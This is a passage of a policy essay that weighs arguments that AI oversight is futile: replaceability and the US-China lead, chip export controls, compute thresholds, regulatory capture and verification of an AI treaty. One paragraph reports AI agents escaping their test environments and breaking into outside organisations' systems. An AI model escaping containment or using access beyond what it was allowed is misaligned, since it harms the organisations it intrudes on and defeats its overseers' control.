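The British philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone equally capable would otherwise take it. Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to count, which people easily confuse with it.

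His best-known example is about small contributions. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes and eats one villager's lunch, so each has plainly harmed somebody. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so they change their method. Every bowl holds a hundred baked beans, and nobody can feel the difference that one bean makes. Each bandit therefore takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry again, but each bandit can say that he did no villager any noticeable harm.

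In Jonathan Glover's example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers. Each bandit eats a hundred beans, the same as the week before, when he took one villager's whole lunch. If taking one bean did no harm at all, taking ten thousand would do none either, and the villagers would not be hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it helps to make up, which he called the principle of divisibility. This principle rules out one argument against AI oversight, that a rule covering a twentieth of the world's AI training is futile because a twentieth is so little. Such a rule may well be insufficient without being futile.

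But the principle doesn't refute the weapons scientist's argument. If a spare bandit waits outside the village to eat whatever beans the others leave, a bandit who stays at home no longer saves any beans, and his excuse is sound if only outcomes matter. Glover also discussed a reply from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person can refuse to take part in a wrong even if it will happen anyway. This may be a good reason to refuse, but it can't rebut a futility claim because it doesn't show that refusing has any effect.

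If one developer declines to build an AI system, a rival will often build it anyway. But this is an excuse for going ahead only if the rival would build all of it, just as soon and just as badly. British defenders of the slave trade made that claim about the French. In any given case, there may be no such rival, or the rival may be less eager or take longer.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Replaceability is the degree to which others do what a restrained actor leaves undone. For delays, a simple formula captures it:

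net slowdown = own slowdown × (1 − replaced share)

A country's own slowdown is how much later it reaches a given capability because of restraint. The replaced share is the percentage of that delay that rivals cancel by getting there first. At 0%, the whole world gets the capability later by the full delay. At 100%, the world sees no delay and restraint is futile. Above 100%, rivals have sped up so much that the capability arrives earlier than if nobody had held back, so restraint has backfired (perversity).

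Suppose it is January 2027, American developers are on course to reach some dangerous capability in January 2028, and Chinese developers are six months behind and will keep to their schedule whatever America does.

| American delay | Americans arrive | Chinese arrive | Net slowdown | Replaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 2028 | July 2028 | 3 months | 0% |
| 6 months | July 2028 | July 2028 | 6 months | 0% |
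| 24 months | January 2030 | July 2028 | 6 months | 75% |
| Permanent | Never | July 2028 | 6 months | Close to 100% |

American restraint alone therefore gains the world up to about six months. People who say "China will build it anyway" tend to picture the case in the last row, where one country gives up AI permanently and its rival replaces nearly all of what it gave up. They are right about the replaced share, but the world still gains the six months.

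To add the perversity claim to the same example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the Americans get there first and 30% if the Chinese do, and that six more months of safety research takes two points off either figure. An American delay of just under six months lowers the chance to about 18%. A delay of 24 months gives China the lead and raises the chance to 28%. If the Chinese developers were as careful as the American ones, the long delay would also lower the chance to 18%. So the perversity claim counts only against delays longer than the lead, and only if the rival is less careful.

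Amodei accepts this limit. According to Bauschard, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei also writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. If the lead is six months, America can't slow down that long alone, and the rest of the time has to come from an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he considers a deal with China even more necessary. On either estimate, American restraint would help but would not be enough by itself.

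A slowdown also has to delay the developer's own progress. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland's group modelled this and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In their modelling, the company's own research made up for around 95% of the delay before any rival had responded. Lifland is more hopeful about a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model for AI research. Applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months, which would fit within a six-month lead, though the estimate is very uncertain.

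### How far behind China is

Six months is a convenient figure for the lead, but the actual lead depends on what is being compared. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. The Associated Press reports in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as the advanced American ones. Bauschard points out that a country can lead in model benchmarks but trail in robotics, manufacturing or adoption, and that a benchmark lead may disappear with the next release. For a claim about dangerous capabilities, what matters is the lead in those capabilities, which may differ from the lead in chatbots.

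America's advantage in compute is much larger, at about nine to one by Parrack's figures. The Decoder reports that a policy paper from Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chip-maker Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total compute capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This gap is wider than Parrack's because it is between two manufacturers, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia's chips.

Parrack argues that America can give up part of its research lead because its compute advantage would let it regain that lead. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If American labs used up a six-month lead on safety work and then resumed at that speed, they would regain it in under seven months. They could also match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips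 and use the rest for safety work or to run AI systems in the economy.

If American labs can do research almost twice as fast, it is strange that they are only a few months ahead. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers copy much of what American developers do. Parrack says the American lead is illusory if China can close it overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it, so he wants developers to use some of the time they gain to improve their security.

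### Whether China's pace depends on America's

In the table, Chinese developers keep to their schedule. If they depend on American work, an American pause slows them too. In January 2027 they had 18 months of work left. If they have less to copy once the Americans stop, and so work at two thirds of their former speed, they need 27 months and arrive in April 2029, a net slowdown of 15 months. But if the pause spurs them to work one and a half times as fast, they arrive in January 2028 and the pause causes no net slowdown. At double speed they arrive in October 2027, three months sooner than anybody would have without the pause.

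American officials and companies have supplied much of the evidence that China's pace depends on America's. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT, which is known as distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also attributes the strength of Chinese labs partly to smuggled chips and to American compute accessed through foreign data centres. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap.

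Anyone who believes this can't also believe that China will reach the same point on the same date whatever America does. If Chinese labs stay close by copying, they will close the remaining gap when America pauses and then find it harder to go further. A pause may therefore end America's lead but slow global progress for longer than the table shows. Relying on this would be a mistake, because it isn't clear how much of China's progress comes from copying, and a country that can no longer copy may invest more in its own research.

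Fear of an American lead could make China more aggressive. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if Beijing thinks American companies are close to AI that can do most human work, it may move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage becomes permanent. If so, China's behaviour depends on America's, and an American sprint could provoke China more than a slowdown would.

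### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

The perversity claim holds only if rivals would be less careful, and Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts this without demonstrating it. China regulates AI. It introduced binding rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, for synthetic media in January 2023, and for generative AI services offered to the public in August 2023. Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI. The United States has no comparable federal statute.

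These rules show that Beijing will burden its own AI companies to pursue aims it cares about. They are weaker evidence that it would slow the development of dangerous models. Many of the requirements concern political content, such as the requirement that services uphold "core socialist values". The generative AI rules also exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, so a developer could train a very dangerous model and use it for its own research without being subject to those rules. However, ABC News reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, which suggests some broader concern.

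The comparison also depends on how careful American companies are, and their safety record in 2026 was poor. During the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack lists further break-ins, including one at a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and says OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents are hard to reconcile with his statement that US companies are "carefully preventing" these risks.

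None of this shows that Chinese labs are safer. They may have had incidents that they didn't disclose, and a censored press would be less likely to find out. Chinese developers could well be somewhat less careful. But no one has published good enough evidence for the ten-percentage-point difference used in the worked example, and the smaller the difference, the weaker the case against a long delay.

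### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, a step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. This is not a futility argument, because Amodei thinks America can usefully act first and that part of the plan doesn't depend on anyone else.

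Amodei is much more negative about stopping altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This objection would be weaker if China also paused, because then no authoritarian state would get ahead. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported in December that Amodei would support a pause on frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

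China's foreign ministry answered the September essay within two days. A spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper AI governance, and called on all parties to develop AI together, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The phrase "Cold War playbook", which made headlines, came from an editorial in the state-run Global Times. Some Western coverage conflated the two, which made the government's reply sound harsher than it was.

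Chinese critics objected mainly to the terms of Amodei's plan. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) cites a Global Times quote from Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, who said Amodei admits that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while it restricts China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

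That is a fair question, but it is about what America would have to offer to get a deal. None of these critics said that China would race ahead whatever America offered. The editorial warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. State media have good reason to sound cooperative, so their statements are only weak evidence that Beijing would sign an agreement, but they are no evidence that it would refuse.

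In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein conclude that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual agreement. A threat makes sense only if the rival's conduct depends on one's own, so their position is nearly the opposite of a futility claim.

Other critics thought Amodei was too soft on China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model that others build on. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, released for anyone to download. Leavy argues that the plan threatens both routes, because it calls for release tests and an owner who can withdraw a model, and these are incompatible with a model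 that anyone can copy. He says China already leads in open weights and that its Qwen models were downloaded three billion times in six months.

Leavy's argument is mostly a jeopardy claim about American influence, but it contains a good point about replaceability. If American companies stop releasing open models, many of their users will switch to Chinese ones, so the replaced share may be very high. But whether American restraint helps keep dangerous capabilities out of open models depends on how capable those Chinese models are. If they trail the best closed models by some months, American restraint still delays when anyone can download a given capability.

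### What exactly makes coordination hard

In April 2026, five months before Amodei's essay, the AI researcher Katja Grace asked why people assume that coordination is so difficult. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) names four people who say AI could be disastrous while racing to build it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Grace asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if all four decided they wanted one. She then asks what obstacle the leader of China presents, and lists some possibilities: nobody has his phone number, he is beyond reason, he will build AI however dangerous it is to his own country, or the others have nothing he wants.

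Grace presents no evidence about any of these possibilities, but her post is useful because it replaces what she calls "international arms race game theory something something" with separate obstacles that someone could check. By the end of 2026 some of them looked weak. The two governments had planned talks on frontier AI risks. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noted reports that Altman would join a state dinner during Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. In the November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for its steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So lack of contact isn't the obstacle, and neither is having nothing to offer, since China plainly wants chips.

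Grace passes too quickly over other real obstacles. The chief executives can't bind their governments, and the American president had just told them he didn't want to slow down. Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. There is also a lot of distrust. Zhang describes Chinese analysts who look for a coordinated anti-China plot behind American statements, and Chinese engineers who have begun to conclude that American AI researchers are motivated by hostility to China. Liu compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Liu's argument is Amodei's with the countries reversed, and each side thinks it has to keep going because the other would be worse.

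These are reasons to expect a difficult negotiation. Several of them depend on decisions in Washington, so "China will build it anyway" is an incomplete summary of the problem.

### Signs that China would build regardless

Lifland recommends that America pause, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown, and resume only if the Chinese government "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may". That condition is a replaceability claim that evidence could support.

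The most direct evidence would be China's response to an American slowdown large enough to notice. If American labs cut their research spending sharply for six months and Chinese labs kept the same budgets, training schedules and share of compute for research, that would suggest China isn't reacting to what America does. No such test has taken place, and nobody could detect a Chinese reaction to a delay of two or three days.

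Evidence about copying would also help. If Chinese developers lost access to American models and foreign data centres but kept releasing new models at the same rate, their progress would look independent. A longer gap between releases would suggest that it depended on that access. Internal planning documents could also resolve much of the question if they showed that Beijing had set its targets without regard to American progress and would keep them under a treaty.

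Negotiations can provide evidence too, but only if the offer is fair. If America proposed equal limits, mutual inspections and some easing of chip restrictions, and Beijing kept refusing as the terms improved, that would be strong evidence that it meant to race. Refusing a deal that kept China in second place would show very little, because a government willing to accept fair terms would refuse it too.

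Even if all of this evidence were gathered and showed that China's schedule was completely fixed, American restraint would still cause a delay equal to the American lead. It would cause no delay only if the United States no longer had a lead.

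## The argument that rules for AI cannot be enforced

A country can slow AI development only if its own developers obey its rules, and many people doubt that any government could make them. They worry that developers would evade the rules, outgrow them or gain control of the people who apply them. This differs from the worry about rivals, who are outside the rules and can lawfully ignore them.

As with audits, evasion makes a rule futile only if the evasion is widespread. The argument has five common versions, which rule out different aims.

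### Nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, block a customer or add a safeguard. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run, copy and modify the model without the developer knowing, and a later order to withdraw the model removes only the official copy. To enforce the order fully, a regulator would have to find every private copy, including those held by the people least willing to give them up. American export controls on encryption had the same problem once the programs were on the internet.

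The argument is correct that open models cannot be recalled once released, and this matters more because they are close behind the best closed ones. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. That figure is based on test scores and user ratings, so the lag may be greater in a skill such as carrying out a long cyberattack. Even so, a law meant to keep some capability permanently on company servers will probably fail.

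Governments can still enforce rules that apply before release. Until a developer publishes the weights, they belong to one company with a known address, and a government can require that company to test the model and forbid it to publish a dangerous one. Few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, so a regulator has few to watch. A good reason to have such rules is that a company cannot recall open weights it released by mistake, whereas it can switch off a closed model.

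A temporary restriction can also be useful. Suppose a developer finds that its new model is very good at breaking into hospital computers. If it keeps the weights private and open models take a year to catch up, hospitals have a year to fix their software.

Release rules have weaknesses of their own. An American rule wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models. A thief could also publish a model that its developer had kept private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could fairly easily confirm that a data centre is secure against the theft of chips, but would find it harder to confirm that it can protect model weights.

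### Fixed compute thresholds lose their grip

Regulators who want to cover only the most powerful models need a way to identify them, preferably before anyone uses them. The usual measure is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

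Critics object that developers keep learning to get more from fewer resources. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for a tiny fraction of a cent a question.

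This estimate bears only indirectly on the EU's threshold, because it measures what it costs to run a model and the threshold counts the operations used to train one. Cheaper chips lower the first number without changing the second. Estimates of the running cost also vary, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of five to ten times a year. For training, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

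*C* / 3ᵗ

so a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2028. Its developer would be well below the EU's threshold with a model just as capable as those the law was written to cover.

That is a good argument for revising the threshold, though people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has been doubling about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, and some researchers want the EU to raise it to 10²⁶. That makes sense if the aim is to monitor only the most advanced models. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall by about two thirds a year, so no single number can serve both aims for long. The Act allows the threshold to be updated but contains no formula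 for doing so.

Regulators can keep a compute threshold tied to a fixed capability by lowering it, but only for some years. At a threefold yearly fall, the threshold would drop a thousandfold in a little over six years, and regulators would have to watch a great many small developers. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it worked. Lawmakers can also use triggers other than compute. New York's new AI law, for example, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That trigger doesn't become easier to avoid as algorithms improve, although it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

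A more basic weakness is that governments rely on developers' own reports of how much compute they used. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom has built an independent way to check these reports.

### What chip controls have done

American controls on chip exports to China are the best test so far of whether a government can enforce a rule about compute against people determined to break it.

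Smugglers have violated chip export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Trade records also look suspicious, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

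Smuggling evidently gives China far less computing power than legal sales would, so a figure of a third does not by itself show that the controls have failed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that if America sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so one year of such sales would supply more than four times the median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

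The controls, which also cover chip-making equipment, help keep Huawei's output to a few percent of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and its manufacturing partner can't buy the machines that print the smallest circuits. Part of the gap would exist anyway, since Nvidia and its suppliers started far ahead. About 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States.

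So if the controls were meant to keep China from building good models, they have failed, since its best models are only months behind. They have done much better at limiting how much compute Chinese companies have for research and for serving customers.

Until recently those companies didn't need to smuggle Nvidia chips to get around the controls, because they could rent them in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,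 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Early reports suggest that the rule matters to the companies it targets. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Another developer, Z.AI, has missed its November target for a new flagship model and may not release it until 2027. Data centres in Asia have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

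This is promising but weak evidence. It comes from unnamed people, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Z.AI's delay is also partly due to American developers getting better at preventing distillation. Z.AI has since released a smaller model, and says a new design lets the smaller model match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Chinese developers may partly make up for lost chips with better methods. Release dates in 2027 will be much more informative than anyone's predictions.

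### The law is too slow

The usual academic source for the claim that law can't keep up with technology is *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. He described a dilemma in which a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a legislator in 2019 could have imposed almost any rule on chatbots, since hardly anybody used one, but couldn't have known which rules would matter. By 2026 the problems were easier to see, but businesses and schools had built their routines around chatbots.

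Collingridge thought that since people will make mistakes about new technologies, they should favour decisions that are easy to correct later. He didn't conclude that control was futile, and his advice suits AI law fairly well, except where a mistake would be irreversible.

Europe provides the best evidence for the pessimists. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models while the Act was going through the legislature. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, with a later date for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Without another delay,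 the last of these duties will begin more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act.

American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

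The states could move quickly partly because they required less. The EU's high-risk duties cover many kinds of product, and companies need detailed technical standards to know whether they comply. A developer can publish its own safety plan or report a serious incident without such standards. Duties like these also apply to new models without anyone rewriting them.

These laws are also rather mild. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Only the California law is in force so far, and nobody has shown that it has made a model safer. Slow lawmaking is a serious problem for detailed rules about particular products, but it hasn't stopped legislators from learning more about what developers do.

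Chip controls show how unevenly government can move. The remote-access rule took effect three days after officials filed it, with public comments to follow, but the gap it closed had been open for four years.

### Companies will capture the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler, whose argument about welfare spending Hirschman discussed, wrote in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. AI is a likely area for capture because regulators need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for a few companies, and those companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups can.

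In 2026 two critics described Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development as regulatory capture, but they wanted opposite remedies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, used the the term for the November plan, which would have Congress require outside testing and let the government block risky training, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Opponents of regulation usually use the phrase to mean that the leading companies want rules that would burden their rivals, and their remedy is fewer rules.

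Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay, which compared its proposed outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf wants a larger role for government, and replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic, he argues, would work among people earning several times as much and would eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's backers paid evaluators equally well, the evaluators would no longer be independent. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

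Sacks's complaint doesn't support a futility claim, because a law that protected Anthropic from competition would have a large effect, though not the advertised one. A perversity claim would fit if the law made AI more dangerous, and a jeopardy claim would fit if it made AI safer but left the market to a few companies. Karpf's complaint is closer to a futility claim, but only for checks that the companies design and pay for. Such checks are unlikely to stop a company when a lot of money is at stake.

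The response to Enron also suggests that lawmakers can reduce capture. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accounting scandals didn't end, but auditors lost one strong reason to please their clients. Legislators could similarly fund AI evaluators through a levy on all developers, limit their moves to companies they have just examined, and give them the right to publish what they find. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges's complaint that METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggested, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. A statute could grant authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The Illinois audits will be an early test of whether compulsory checks on AI developers are more independent than voluntary ones.

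### Nobody can verify a treaty

States won't restrain themselves for long if they suspect that others are cheating. If nobody can detect a secret AI project, a treaty may restrain only honest states, and it will probably collapse once they realise this. Sceptics made the same objection to a ban on nuclear tests.

The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would be unusually demanding to verify. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The coalition would monitor three things:

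- **Training.** The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models of that size.
- **Chips.** Governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.
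- **Research.** The treaty restricts work on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

They believe this would be technically sufficient if it started now, but say it is infeasible at present because governments have no political will to adopt it.

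Researchers outside MIRI are more cautious about the technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must check that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that no undeclared ones exist. They describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence, three that use equipment in or around the chips and three that rely on people. Independence is valuable because a cheater has to escape every method at once. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the cheater would escape all of them only 12.5% of the time.

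The methods differ a great deal in how ready they are:

| Method | What it could show | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Violations of any kind | Need little preparation, but depend on how loyal the cheater's staff are (Baker and colleagues) |
| Cloud providers' records | Who used how many chips | Available now, but omit privately owned chips (Ansari) |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are | Works now for rough detection, with unknown error rates (Ansari) |
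| Software that recognises AI training | What a known cluster is doing | 95% accurate in cooperative settings, not systematically tested against cheats (Ansari) |
| Counters built into chips | How much compute each chip has used | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread (Ansari) |

A government that began work on built-in counters in January 2027 would have them in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that by then chip manufacturing may have spread beyond the few companies whose dominance makes such a scheme practical. A treaty signed before then would have to rely on inspectors and informants. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

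Hidden data centres are the harder half of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents is detectable, but it relies on a single analysis. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in ordinary training, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 10,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, but would take about six years to reach 10²⁷. The finding is therefore encouraging for a treaty that limits only enormous training runs, but of little help to one as strict as MIRI's. Smaller facilities may also be detectable, since the analysis didn't establish a minimum size, but researchers have done little work on how well a state could conceal a facility.

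Some sceptics doubt that AI offers anything suitable to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. It finds no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty under which states promise that their models will be safe. It has less force against limits on chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure. But even a verifiable treaty may not reduce the danger, and Baker and colleagues concede that choosing technical limits that do so is a separate, unsolved problem.

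MIRI's limits on research respond to that problem and are probably the hardest part of its draft treaty to enforce. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit on private chips seems adequate for today's algorithms. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same chips could match that capability two years later with about five months' work. The treaty therefore has to stop the improvements as well, and inspectors can't detect an idea by its heat or power use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations, but it ranks them by informal judgment. Nobody can say how long MIRI's treaty would hold until someone tests the best of these methods against people who are really hiding their work.

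## The argument that oversight comes too late or does too little

Even a rule that everyone obeys is futile if it comes after the danger or is far too weak to affect it. Pessimists about AI risk make this argument, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. On 1 April 2022 he posted an essay on the forum LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and that people should instead try to die with slightly more dignity. Because he posted it on April Fools' Day, some readers wondered whether he was joking. In a reply titled *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish (2022) noted that Yudkowsky had said nearly all of it on other days too.

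Most of what Yudkowsky called hopeless was technical research and voluntary restraint by companies. He expected that tools for looking inside a model might one day produce a vague warning, and that managers would carry on because nobody could fix the problem and rivals were close behind. He thought that if Google DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This claim about replaceability still implies that restraint by the two companies would gain about a year.

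### Why Yudkowsky counted in log odds

Yudkowsky didn't conclude that people should stop trying. He worried about motivation, because at the odds he believed in, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He therefore proposed measuring effort by how much it raises humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a 0.01% chance adds about as much as doubling a 1% chance.

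The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A 1% chance gives odds of 1/99 and a 2% chance gives odds of 2/98, which is slightly more than double. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
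|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |

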